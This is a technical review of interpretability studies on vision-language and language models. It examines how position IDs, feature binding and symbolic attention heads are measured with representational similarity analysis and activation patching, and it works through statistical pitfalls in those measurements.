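Representations in all four Qwen models, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters), clearly matched the relative target better than the image-based one. The result was similar for Idefics2-8B, but the difference was smaller for LLaVA-1.5 at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* found the same pattern, with minor differences.

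Assouel and colleagues plot the scores as curves over layers and give no table of peak values. The curve in the main text is labeled Qwen2-VL, but its axis runs to layer 35 and Qwen2-VL has only 28 layers. The curve may belong to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36. An appendix plots Qwen2-VL separately with an axis that fits its layer count, so the mismatch affects layer numbers read from the main-text curve but not the overall finding.

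In a principal component analysis of Qwen2-VL, the last-token activations for the central object clustered mainly by arrangement, although the object was always in the same cell of the image. This rules out a code for absolute position alone but doesn't establish a relative code, because the arrangement determines the central object's relative place. A vector that encoded only the block's location ("the objects are at the top left") would produce the same clusters. RSA over all the missing objects excludes that explanation. Every relative place occurs in every arrangement, so a code for the block's location alone would score about zero against the relative target.

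Assouel and colleagues suggest that the weaker preference in LLaVA-1.5 could come from its position embeddings or its much smaller training set. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder learns a separate embedding for each absolute patch position, as *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) describes, whereas Qwen2-VL's encoder uses a rotary scheme in which attention depends on the displacement between patches. But Idefics2's encoder also has learned absolute embeddings, and that model behaved like the Qwen family. The training set therefore seems the more likely cause, although these models differ in many other ways and nobody has varied one factor at a time.

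### How much the two targets overlap

An object's position in the grid depends partly on its position in the block, so the two targets are correlated. A representation that encodes only one will therefore also partly match the other.

The overlap is easiest to calculate with squared distances, assuming that all arrangements and all missing places are equally frequent. For columns, let *r* be 0 if the object is in the left column of the block and 1 if it is in the right, and let *a* be 0 if the block starts in the first column of the grid and 1 if it starts in the second. The object's column in the grid is *a* + *r*.

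For a random pair of trials, let *u* be the difference in *r* and *v* the difference in *a*. Each is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and they are independent. The squared distances between the columns are

relative: *u*²

absolute: (*u* + *v*)² = *u*² + *v*² + 2*uv*

The terms *u*² and *v*² each have a variance of ¼, and 2*uv* has a variance of 1. The three terms are uncorrelated, so the absolute squared distance has a variance of 3/2. The part it shares with the relative one, *u*², accounts for ¼ of that 3/2, or one sixth. The correlation is the square root of this share:

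√(1/6) ≈ 0.41

Rows behave the same way as columns and are independent of them, so adding rows leaves the correlation at 0.41. The paper's formula uses plain distances, and the same kind of calculation for these over all possible pairs gives 0.374.

Moving the blocks further apart would reduce the overlap. In a 4 × 4 grid with a block in each corner, the correlation for squared distances falls to 0.17. But the blocks would then share no cells, so the experiment would lose the pairs that separate the hypotheses most sharply, those with the same place in the image but different places in the block.

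### Separating the scores with partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how well the model similarity matrix agrees with one target after removing what the other target can explain. If *R* is the relative alignment score, *A* the absolute one and *o* the correlation between the targets, then

absolute score, controlling for relative = (*A* − *R* × *o*) / √((1 − *R*²)(1 − *o*²))

Swapping *R* and *A* gives the controlled relative score. Suppose a layer scores 0.80 for relative position and 0.30 for absolute position. The overlap alone would produce an absolute score of 0.80 × 0.374 ≈ 0.30, so the controlled absolute score is about zero and there is no evidence of an absolute code. If the absolute score were 0.50 instead, the controlled score would be 0.36, and relative position could not fully explain the absolute score.

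Regression on both targets together also separates their contributions. If position is coded only relative to other objects, the absolute target should get a weight of about zero. Assouel and colleagues correlate each target separately and report neither analysis, so part of the absolute score in their plots probably comes from the absolute target's correlation with the relative one.

The table below shows the scores an ideal code would get. It assumes that the activations contain a separate vector for each place, at right angles to the vectors for all other places. Where two kinds of information are present, both contribute equally to the squared length.

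| Information at the last token | Relative score | Absolute score | Relative, controlled | Absolute, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative place | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Absolute place | 0.20 | 0.74 | −0.13 | 0.73 |
| Relative and absolute place | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Relative place and location of the block | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The comparison is biased towards the relative hypothesis. A model with equal amounts of both codes would score 0.79 for relative and 0.66 for absolute position, and partial correlation does not remove the gap. The gap arises because, as in the main experiment, a code that gives each place its own separate vector fits a distance-graded target less well with nine places than with four. For such codes, replacing both targets with tables that have a 1 for the same place and a 0 for any other would solve the problem, since a regression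 would recover the equal weights exactly.

The last row of the table affects what "relative" means here. An object's place in the block and the block's location in the grid together determine the object's absolute position, so a model could keep all the information about absolute position and still show a clear preference for the relative target. Adding a third target for the block's location would detect this.

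The small difference seen in LLaVA-1.5 could also have two explanations. The model might mix relative and absolute codes, or it might have a relative code that is weak compared with everything else at the last token. If other variation halved both scores in the table's first row, to about 0.47 and 0.16, the difference between them would also halve, but the controlled absolute score would stay close to zero. The reproduction gives some support to the second explanation, since it found weak position alignment at the last token of LLaVA-1.5-7B even in the ordinary task.

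### Moving a position ID into another image

Patching avoids the overlap because the two hypotheses predict different answers. Assouel and colleagues used pairs of images with the block in different corners of the grid. One image supplies the position ID and the other receives it:

1. In the supplying image, the prompt names three of the four objects. The missing one is in the centre of the grid, which in the paper's illustration is the bottom right of the block.
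2. The researchers save the outputs of the ID selection heads at the last token, where these heads should carry the missing object's position ID.
3. In the receiving image, the prompt names only two of the four objects. One unnamed object is in the centre of the grid, and the other is at the bottom right of the block.
4. They insert the saved outputs at the last token of this second run and check which object the model names.

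For example, if the block in the receiving image is at the top right of the grid, its bottom-left object is in the centre of the grid. An absolute ID should make the model name that object, while a relative ID should make it name the bottom-right object, one cell to the right. Either object would correctly continue the caption, so the patch only has to influence which of the two the model names and doesn't have to cause an error.

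Assouel and colleagues report that the patching results match the RSA. The Qwen models followed the relative prediction, and the difference was smaller in LLaVA-1.5. They tested every model from the RSA except Idefics2, so this experiment provides no causal support for a relative code in that model. The reproduction obtained similar patching results, but it tried up to 99 heads and kept the number of heads that worked best for each model, which can only raise the success rates.

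The agreement between the methods is more convincing than either result alone. RSA covers the whole residual stream at the last token. The patch covers only the outputs of selected heads, but it shows how later layers use them. If those outputs contained both the place in the block and the location of the block, the model's answer would show which one the later layers use to find the object's features. In the Qwen models, they mainly use the place in the block.

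The model's preferences could affect the result, since both unnamed objects are acceptable answers. By default, Qwen2-VL describes 2 × 2 grids row by row. In the illustrated case this habit works against the relative hypothesis, because the central object comes before the bottom-right one in reading order wherever the receiving block is. If the supplying block were at the bottom right of the grid, the habit would favour the relative answer. The plot of the patching results compares the two predictions but does not include a rate for runs without a patch, which would show how much the habit contributes.

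### Relative place or order in a list

The model could also code each object's place in reading order. In a full 2 × 2 block, the top-left object is always first, the top-right one second, and so on, so neither the RSA nor the patching test can distinguish a vector for each relative place from a vector for each place in the order. Leaving one cell of the block empty would distinguish them. Without a top-right object, for instance, the bottom-left object would move from third to second while staying at the bottom left.

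Assouel and colleagues did rely on order in an experiment with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where no grid defines the positions. They prompted the model with the start of a numbered list ("In this image there is 1. a") and recorded the first two objects it named. Over many photographs, they averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads just before the model named its first object. They then took a new photograph, supplied the first object's name in the prompt, and replaced the heads' outputs with this average just before the model named the second object. If the average encodes "the first object", the model should name the first object again.

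They ran this test on three Qwen2.5-VL models and two LLaVA-1.5 models, and take the results as evidence that models also use position IDs for real photographs. The first object is in a different place in each photograph, so averaging across photographs should blur its exact location and keep what first objects have in common. Some location information may remain, because a model may tend to start on the left or with a large object in the middle. The LLaVA results were again the weakest, with lower success rates in the reproduction than in the paper.

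## Position alignment when objects share colours and shapes

The binding problem arises because a system describes different objects with one shared set of features. A model can reuse its codes for "red" and "square" in new combinations, but the codes alone do not specify which colour belongs to which shape. People have the same difficulty when they must judge a picture quickly. After seeing a green square and a red circle, they may report a red square, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. With more time, they avoid it by attending to one object at a time.

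Errors are more likely when objects share features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, showed this for that year's VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models always detected a green circle among red circles, however many there were. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially with more. When the models described whole scenes, they made the most errors if the scenes had many "feature triplets". These are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixed up their features could report a yellow X.

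A calculation shows how shared colours and shapes could affect position IDs. When an ID retrieval head matches "red square" to the image, its attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the dot product between query and key. If every matching feature adds 2 to the dot product, the red square gets a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6, an object with only the same colour or only the same shape gets e² ≈ 7.4, and any other object gets 1. When all four objects in a 2 × 2 grid differ in colour and shape, the red square receives 95% of the attention. When they are the four combinations of two colours and two shapes, it receives only 78%, and the rest of what the head copies comes from the other objects. On 3 × 3 grids, the red square's shares are 87% and 62%.

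VLMs represent objects in a way that allows partial matches. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, averaged image-token activations to get one vector for each of 36 colour–shape combinations. In three open VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3), combinations that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than those that shared neither. The models were also worse at finding an object when another object in the image had a similar vector. When the target was present, accuracy correlated at −0.90 to −0.97 with the similarity between the target and its closest competitor. Crowding may account for part of this correlation, because the images held 2 to 40 shapes and the closest competitor tends to be more similar when there are more shapes.

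### Low- and high-entropy images

Assouel and colleagues built pairs of datasets that differ in feature entropy, which is how varied the colours and shapes in an image are.

| Grid | Low entropy | High entropy | Trials in each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | All 4 combinations of 2 colours and 2 shapes | The 4 most distinct combinations of 4 colours and 4 shapes | 1,600 |
| 3 × 3 | All 9 combinations of 3 colours and 3 shapes | 9 objects, each with its own colour and shape | 4,050 |
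| 4 × 4 (preprint only) | All 16 combinations of 4 colours and 4 shapes | 16 combinations of 9 colours and 9 shapes | 5,120 |

A low-entropy image contains 4, 36 or 144 feature triplets, depending on the grid. High-entropy images on the two smaller grids contain none. On the 4 × 4 grid, some objects must share features even in high-entropy images, because there are 16 objects and only nine colours.

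Illusory conjunctions cannot occur in the low-entropy images because every combination of their colours and shapes is present. A wrong answer made from those features must therefore repeat an object that the caption has already named. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies a wrong answer as misbinding if it matches another object of the same class in the image. Practically every low-entropy error would meet that standard, but some could also occur because the model failed to track which objects the caption had named.

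In the preprint, position alignment in Qwen2-VL was weaker under low entropy, both at the caption tokens and at the last token. Assouel and colleagues then plotted the comparison for seven models, four from the Qwen family and three from the LLaVA family, and described the weakening as a general result. They gave curves but no table of scores, so the size of the effect in each model is hard to tell. The overall level of alignment differs between models. At the commas, it reaches about 0.8 for Qwen2-VL on one of the grids but stays below 0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both.

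### Comparing scores across two sets of images

Changing the objects in the images can change the position alignment score even if the model encodes position exactly as before, because the images also affect similarity in other ways. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives an extreme case where task-irrelevant variation dominates the comparison and makes two functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different.

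The obvious source of other variation here is the missing object's colour and shape. Suppose that the similarity of two trials is

constant + *p* × (1 if the missing object is in the same cell, otherwise 0) + *f* × feature target

where *p* and *f* are the same under both entropy conditions. The position score is then

*c* × √(*p*²*V*ₚ / (*p*²*V*ₚ + *f*²*V*_f))

*V*ₚ and *V*_f are the variances of the same-cell term and the feature target. The constant *c* is what a pure position code would score, 0.95 on a 2 × 2 grid and 0.69 on a 3 × 3 grid. The same-cell term has the same variance under both conditions, but the variance of the feature target changes:

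| Grid and condition | Variance of the feature target | Position score if *p* = *f* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2, high entropy | 0.188 | 0.67 |
| 2 × 2, low entropy | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| 3 × 3, high entropy | 0.099 | 0.49 |
| 3 × 3, low entropy | 0.111 | 0.47 |

On the 2 × 2 grid, an unchanged position code would score higher under low entropy, the opposite of what Assouel and colleagues found. The feature target varies less under low entropy because half of all pairs of trials share exactly one feature and get an intermediate value of 0.5. On the 3 × 3 grid, the bias is in the same direction as their result, but it is only about 0.02.

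The caption's wording would also raise the position score in the low-entropy condition. If the last token held a count of the caption's colour and shape words, the cosine similarities would vary less under low entropy, because captions for different missing objects would share more words. The variance would be about a quarter of its high-entropy value on the 2 × 2 grid and 15% on the 3 × 3 grid, leaving less variation to compete with position. So neither the objects' features nor the caption easily explains the weaker alignment, provided the network gives them the same weight in both conditions.

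Wrong answers are a more serious complication. In the preprint, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the 3 × 3 grid fell from 99% under high entropy to 89% under low entropy. Suppose that the last token always encodes one cell perfectly clearly, but encodes a wrong cell whenever the answer is wrong. With accuracy *q*, *N* cells and all wrong cells equally likely, the score shrinks by a factor of

(*q* − (1 − *q*)/(*N* − 1))²

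The expression is squared because every similarity involves two trials. For accuracies of 99% and 89%, the factors are 0.98 and 0.77, so a pure position code would score 0.67 under high entropy and 0.53 under low entropy. The average score can therefore drop substantially even when the position code is equally clear on every trial, if it sometimes encodes the wrong position. Assouel and colleagues do not report scores for correct trials alone, which would help to distinguish this case from a code that is less clear on every trial.

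A probe would allow a more direct comparison. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares datasets by dividing the binding information that a probe finds by the total uncertainty about which objects are present. For the missing object's position, the total uncertainty is the same under both conditions (2 bits for four equally likely cells and 3.2 bits for nine), so a position probe's results could be compared without correction. The probe would also give a prediction for each trial, showing whether the errors come from confident codes for the wrong cell.

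### Patching in positions from high-entropy trials

Assouel and colleagues also tested whether better position codes would improve the answers. In the preprint, they averaged Qwen2-VL's residual stream at the last token over high-entropy trials where the missing object was in a given cell. They then replaced the vector at layer 18 with this average during low-entropy trials where the missing object was in the same cell.

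For the conference paper, they used four other models, changed only the outputs of the ID selection heads, and took the averages from high-entropy trials that the model had answered correctly. The last column below is the gain from the patch divided by the difference between accuracy on high- and low-entropy trials.

| Model | High entropy | Low entropy | Low entropy, patched | Share of gap closed |
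|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Residual stream, layer 18** | | | | |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL, 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| **ID selection heads** | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The first patch leaves 45–50% of the gap unexplained and the second leaves 50–89%. The shares for Qwen2-VL are rough, each uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way if the margins in the preprint are standard errors.

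These gains are good evidence that faulty position information causes some of the errors. The averages come from images with other objects, so they can hardly supply the missing object's colour and shape. But the researchers choose each average using the correct position, so the patch gives the model the right location. This would help whether the original position code was weak or clearly encoded the wrong cell. A useful control would patch in an average from correct low-entropy trials. If that worked just as well, supplying the right location would explain the benefit without the high-entropy code being any better.

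The patches also bypass ID retrieval at the caption tokens, so a mistake there should matter less once the last token has the right position. According to the preprint, the cause of the weaker position IDs is unknown. The patching result is compatible with a fault at either stage.

The limits of patching may explain part of the remaining gap. After a patch at layer 18, heads in the next few layers can still read unreliable IDs from the caption and add a wrong position. Replacing the whole vector also removes any other information stored at the last token, such as a record of the objects already named. Patching selected heads removes less of this information, but the other heads can still add a competing position.

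Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained the least because its high-entropy position IDs were less precise, as its accuracy of 70.3% indicates. Imprecise IDs can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5-13B was only slightly more accurate under high entropy but closed nearly three times as much of its gap. It also closed a little more of its gap than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was far more accurate.

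The other possibility is that the model has the right position but retrieves the wrong features. The information it needs to retrieve the right ones is probably available in the image tokens. Huang and colleagues trained probes on DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder, using images with 18 objects that shared six colours and six shapes. A probe with access to all the image patches recovered 92% of the information about which colour–shape combinations were present, while the best probe on the encoder's single summary token recovered less than half. VLMs normally receive the full set of patches, so much of the difficulty may lie in how the language model uses them. However, none of the models Assouel and colleagues patched has DINOv2 as its encoder, and a language model may be unable to use everything that a trained probe can.

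### Pointing at objects one by one

If interference between objects causes these errors, dealing with one object at a time should reduce them. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training VLMs to write each object's coordinates before describing it.

The first analysis applied RSA to single-object images, averaging the image-token vectors for each of 16 colour–shape combinations over 81 positions and comparing the resulting similarities with two targets. The compositional target gives an intermediate similarity to combinations that share one feature, while the conjunctive target treats any two different combinations as equally dissimilar. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.93 on the first and 0.63 on the second. The conjunctive target is constant off the diagonal, so the comparison must include the diagonal. If sharing one feature counts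 as 0.5, the two targets then correlate at 0.63. A purely compositional code would therefore get the same conjunctive score, so the model's 0.63 is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code.

The more direct evidence of interference comes from attention. In images with 50 objects, the model attended mainly to objects that shared a colour or a shape with the target object. Such partial matches could also make an ID retrieval head attend to the wrong places, although the experiment did not measure position IDs.

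Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained one version of the model to answer immediately and another to point first. For visual search, every training image contained either one target or none. Both versions became almost perfect at finding a single target, but only the pointing version still worked on images with more targets, up to 50. More targets should make the task easier, so the version that answered immediately had probably learned a statistical shortcut. For counting, they trained both versions on images with at most ten objects and tested them on images with 11–15. The pointing version still did well, but the other version's accuracy fell to zero.

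After the training, the model attended more to the target and much less to the other objects. Models did worse when they wrote dots instead of coordinates, or gave the coordinates after the description. This fits the three-stage account, in which the model uses an object's position to retrieve its features. Pointing puts that position into the text, where later tokens can attend to it.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their main evidence is accuracy on search and counting tasks, and they did not compare position alignment before and after training. On photographs, both versions of the model struggled even with counts in the training range, although the pointing version again generalised better to larger counts.

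## Similarity structure in single attention heads of language models

The alignment scores for Qwen2-VL describe the whole residual stream, but RSA can also be applied to the output of a single head to show what that head contributes. The clearest example is a text-only study, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Llama-3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, completes sequences of arbitrary words that follow a rule.

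The third word repeats the first under the ABA rule ("pen sky pen") and the second under the ABB rule ("pen sky sky"). Each prompt contains two complete examples, then a third that stops after two words. Every word is a single token, and no word appears in more than one example. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

The model has to determine whether the missing token repeats the first token of its example (role A) or the second (role B), and learned associations between words don't help with this. A role is therefore much like a place in an image, and the token is like the object in it.

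Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head do the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third token of each complete example. They compare it with the two tokens before it and output its role.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the last token of the prompt. They collect the roles from the complete examples and output the role that the missing token should have.
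- Retrieval heads, in later layers, also act at the last token. They use the role to find the right token in the unfinished example and copy it.

### Four prompts that separate role from token

For every set of words, Yang and colleagues wrote four prompts. With made-up words, they look like this:

| Prompt | Rule | Role of the missing token | Missing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| pen sky pen, oak tin oak, fox jar … | ABA | A | fox |
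| pen sky pen, oak tin oak, jar fox … | ABA | A | jar |
| sky pen pen, tin oak oak, jar fox … | ABB | B | fox |
| sky pen pen, tin oak oak, fox jar … | ABB | B | jar |

Either answer can have either role. With 40 sets of words, there are 160 prompts and 12,720 pairs.

The target similarity matrix for role has a 1 for every pair of prompts with the same role. If the ABA prompts come first, the ones form two large square blocks. The target for tokens has a 1 only where the missing token is the same. Each prompt shares its missing token with just one other prompt, so the ones lie on the main diagonal and on one thin diagonal line on each side of it.

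At the third token of a complete example, the rule can affect a head's output but the order of "fox" and "jar" cannot, because that order appears later in the prompt and a language model's heads cannot attend to later tokens. The comparison still works for symbol abstraction heads, because the third token is "pen" under both rules but has a different role in each.

### Alignment scores of the three kinds of head

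Yang and colleagues computed a similarity matrix for each head they had selected, then averaged the matrices within each kind of head, giving more weight to heads with a larger causal effect. They did this for the heads' outputs, queries, keys and values. Each cell below gives the alignment score for role, then the score for token.

| | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
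| Output | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.35 |
| Query | 0.30 / 0.41 | – | 0.57 / 0.06 |
| Key | 0.62 / 0.22 | – | 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Value | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

Retrieval heads fit the proposal best. Their queries match the role target and their values match the token target, as one would expect of a head that looks up a token by its role. Symbol abstraction heads fit less well. If they compare tokens, their keys should mainly encode tokens, but the keys score 0.62 for role and only 0.22 for token.

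The queries and keys of symbolic induction heads could encode either the role of the preceding token or the current position within the example. Both possibilities predict the same similarities under the ABA and ABB rules, so Yang and colleagues switched to the four-token rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC, where the predictions differ. Position within the example scored 0.63 for queries and 0.73 for keys, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding token's role.

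### Token identity in the role heads

The similarity matrices for the outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads show the blocks predicted for role, but also the diagonal lines predicted for tokens, so these outputs are not purely abstract. For symbolic induction heads, the diagonal lines seem to conflict with a token score of only 0.03.

The token score is low because only 80 of the 12,720 pairs share an answer token, while half share a role. Even a strong effect on those 80 pairs hardly changes the correlation. Those pairs also always differ in role, so a head with a role score of 0.69 and no information about tokens would have a token score of about −0.05.

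Regressing on both targets corrects for this, and the published scores are enough to estimate that regression. In symbolic induction heads, sharing the answer raises similarity about three quarters as much as sharing the role does. In symbol abstraction heads, sharing the token has about two to three times the effect of sharing the role, and in retrieval heads about 16 times. Part of the token effect could come from other words, since two prompts with the same answer contain exactly the same words in a different order. Even so, a role score of 0.69 beside a token score of 0.03 makes the outputs look much more abstract than they are.

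The averaging also leaves unclear whether every head mixes role and token, or some heads encode role and others encode token. Either could produce blocks and diagonal lines in the same average.

A decoder gives better evidence that the role information itself is abstract. Yang and colleagues trained one to tell ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs for one set of tokens, then tested it on entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98% of the time for both kinds of head. Some part of the output therefore encodes the role the same way whatever the tokens are, even though other parts vary with them.

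However, this part may encode the rule as a whole rather than the role. With only two rules, role A always goes with ABA and role B with ABB, so either encoding would give the same results. Adding rules that end in the same role, such as ABCA and ABBA, would distinguish between these possibilities.

Patching between prompts with different tokens tests whether the leftover token information matters to later layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) patched the outputs of symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, patching from a prompt with different tokens had 69% of the effect of patching from one with matching tokens, and in Qwen 3-4B it had 52%. So the same kind of head can be almost independent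 of tokens in one model and partly dependent on them in another.

### Choosing heads by their effect first

Yang and colleagues found these heads by activation patching rather than RSA, using the causal mediation score later used for the VLM heads. They computed similarities only afterwards.

To find heads that carry the role, they patched between two prompts with the same answer but different rules, such as the two "fox" prompts above. Patching a head that carries only the token makes no difference, because the answer is "fox" in both runs. If a head carries the role, inserting its output from the ABB run into the ABA run should change the answer to "jar". Patching at the third token of the complete examples identifies symbol abstraction heads, and patching at the last token identifies symbolic induction heads. To find retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule but different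 answers, so only a head that carries the token should change the result.

They averaged the scores over 200 pairs of prompts and kept the heads that passed a permutation test. If patching had no effect, there would be less than a 5% chance that any of the model's 5,120 heads would exceed the test's threshold. In the first version of the paper, they had kept the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind.

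Before using RSA, the researchers knew that the heads affected the answer and roughly what information they carried. RSA added a comparison across words. Each patch swapped outputs between prompts made of the same words, so patching would also have worked if a head had a separate code for every combination of word and role, such as "fox in role A". The blocks in the similarity matrix appear only if the code for a role is similar across different words.

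Selecting heads first by patching between two rules misses any head that does the same thing under both, as Wessel points out. The published alignment scores also cover only the selected heads, so they don't show whether role structure is special to these heads or common throughout the model.

### Scanning every head for a high score

The alternative is to compute an alignment score for every head and pick the highest. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) did this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* and compared the result with patching. Their 1,050 prompts illustrated seven relations between words, such as antonyms or singular and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. Their target similarity matrix had a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

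In Llama 3.1 70B, the 20 heads with the highest alignment scores and the 20 with the largest patching effects had no head in common. The top 100 of each list shared six heads, where chance would give about two. The lists overlapped more in the 8B model, where the top 100 shared 28 heads and chance would give about ten. When patching between formats, none of the five heads with the largest effect was among the top five by RSA in any of the six format combinations tested on the 70B model.

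This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. They found that a head's score for symbolic induction correlates at 0.86 with its score for producing function vectors, the task representations that Opiełka and colleagues locate by patching. Yang and colleagues found strong role structure in heads of this type, but Opiełka and colleagues found that such heads matched the target poorly. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues changed the words in their prompts but kept one format, while Opiełka and colleagues also changed the format. The heads with large patching effects grouped prompts by relation within the multiple-choice format, but their outputs for the same relation were nearly at right angles between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. Whether a head looks abstract therefore depends on which variation the target ignores.

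A match to a target from outside the model is an even weaker guide to a head's causal effect. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared heads with electrode recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at sequences such as AAABAAA and chose the next item. The target was the table of similarities among the recordings for eight such patterns. Across 17 language models, the rank correlation between a head's match to this target and its patching effect averaged 0.017.

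Pinier and colleagues also removed heads in order of each score and measured how much accuracy the models lost compared with removing random heads. The loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for heads ranked by patching effect and at 12.8 points for heads ranked by similarity to the brain recordings. Ranking heads by RSA with a "same pattern" target gave a peak of 20.7 points. So a well-chosen target does help to find heads that matter, though much less than patching does. (Scanning thousands of heads will also turn up some high scores by chance.)

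### Why an aligned head may not affect the answer

Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so a head could match a target perfectly while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. Dividing a head's outputs by 100, for example, would not change its alignment score.

A large contribution may also have no effect if later layers do not use the directions it occupies. Attention weights always sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when doing so is not useful. Pinier and colleagues suggest that this partly explains a group of heads that attend to the one unrepeated item in a sequence. Similar heads appeared in all 17 models, yet removing them did less damage on average than removing random heads.

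Other heads may carry the same information, in which case removing or patching one head changes little because later layers can use the rest. Opiełka and colleagues propose this backup role as one explanation for their RSA-selected heads. In Pinier and colleagues' study of Llama-3.1 70B, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated items lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier still identified the pattern from later heads with 100% accuracy.

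Finally, a head may influence the answer only under conditions that the patching experiment did not create. Opiełka and colleagues built prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, then asked about "salty". The model gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. Summing the average outputs of RSA-selected heads and amplifying the result raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, depending on the format the outputs came from. The same intervention did little in prompts without examples. These heads seem able to strengthen a task already present in the prompt but unable to start one, which the original patching test required because its prompts were scrambled.

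### How symbol abstraction heads emerge in training

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA/ABB task to find out what makes such heads appear. The main model was a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. Each of its prompts contained one complete example and one unfinished example.

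They again used patching to select heads and found three candidates in the first layer. They then compared the heads' outputs across many contexts and averaged the similarity matrices, weighted by causal effect. Outputs were similar whenever two contexts followed the same rule, regardless of the tokens. The three heads also attended from the third token to the earlier token it repeats, as symbol abstraction heads do in large models. They found no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the residual stream at the last token changed over the layers in a rule-dependent way that moved the correct token into the directions that determine the output.

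To compare training conditions, Li and Webb used an intervention in place of RSA. At the third token, they subtracted the average activation for one role and added the average for the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model then gave the answer required by the opposite rule. They measured it when a model first became accurate, and it rose with the diversity of the training data:

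| Training data | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | Near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | Near 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Tokens that only ever have one role | Near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |

The result for 200 prompts is the least informative, because those models never learned to solve new problems. The last row is more convincing. When every token always had the same role in training, the models still solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly, but by memorizing which token goes with which role.

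Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, rather than architecture, drives the emergence of these mechanisms. Even a network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%. A role code that later layers use therefore emerges reliably, but symbol abstraction heads are only one way to produce it. Network size did matter, however. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for the 12-layer one. The larger model developed the role code only after much more training.

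A second task is closer to the position IDs of VLMs. The model reads two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", then a name, and must give the matching attribute. For RSA, Li and Webb wrote each of 20 problems twice, with the pairs in opposite orders but the same name at the end. Two heads in the first layer had the largest causal effect on which pair the model looked up. The outputs of heads selected for this step grouped by whether the name belonged to the first or second pair, regardless of which name it was. Heads that retrieve the attribute showed the same grouping, and their similarity matrix also had a diagonal line linking problems with the same tokens.

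## How a question about shape or colour changes the similarity of image tokens

In the missing-object experiments, attention heads retrieve an object's place, colour and shape from the image tokens. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) examines whether a question can change the image tokens themselves. The question must come before the image to do this, because the language model's heads copy only from the current token and earlier ones. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) had already found that text placed before an image changes the image tokens in ways that help with a task. Its control runs showed that the effect depended on the text's content, not just its presence.

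### Thirty-six objects and two questions

Song and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 36 images of single objects, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes. The model processed every image twice, once with the question "What is the shape of this object?" and once with "What is the color of this object?".

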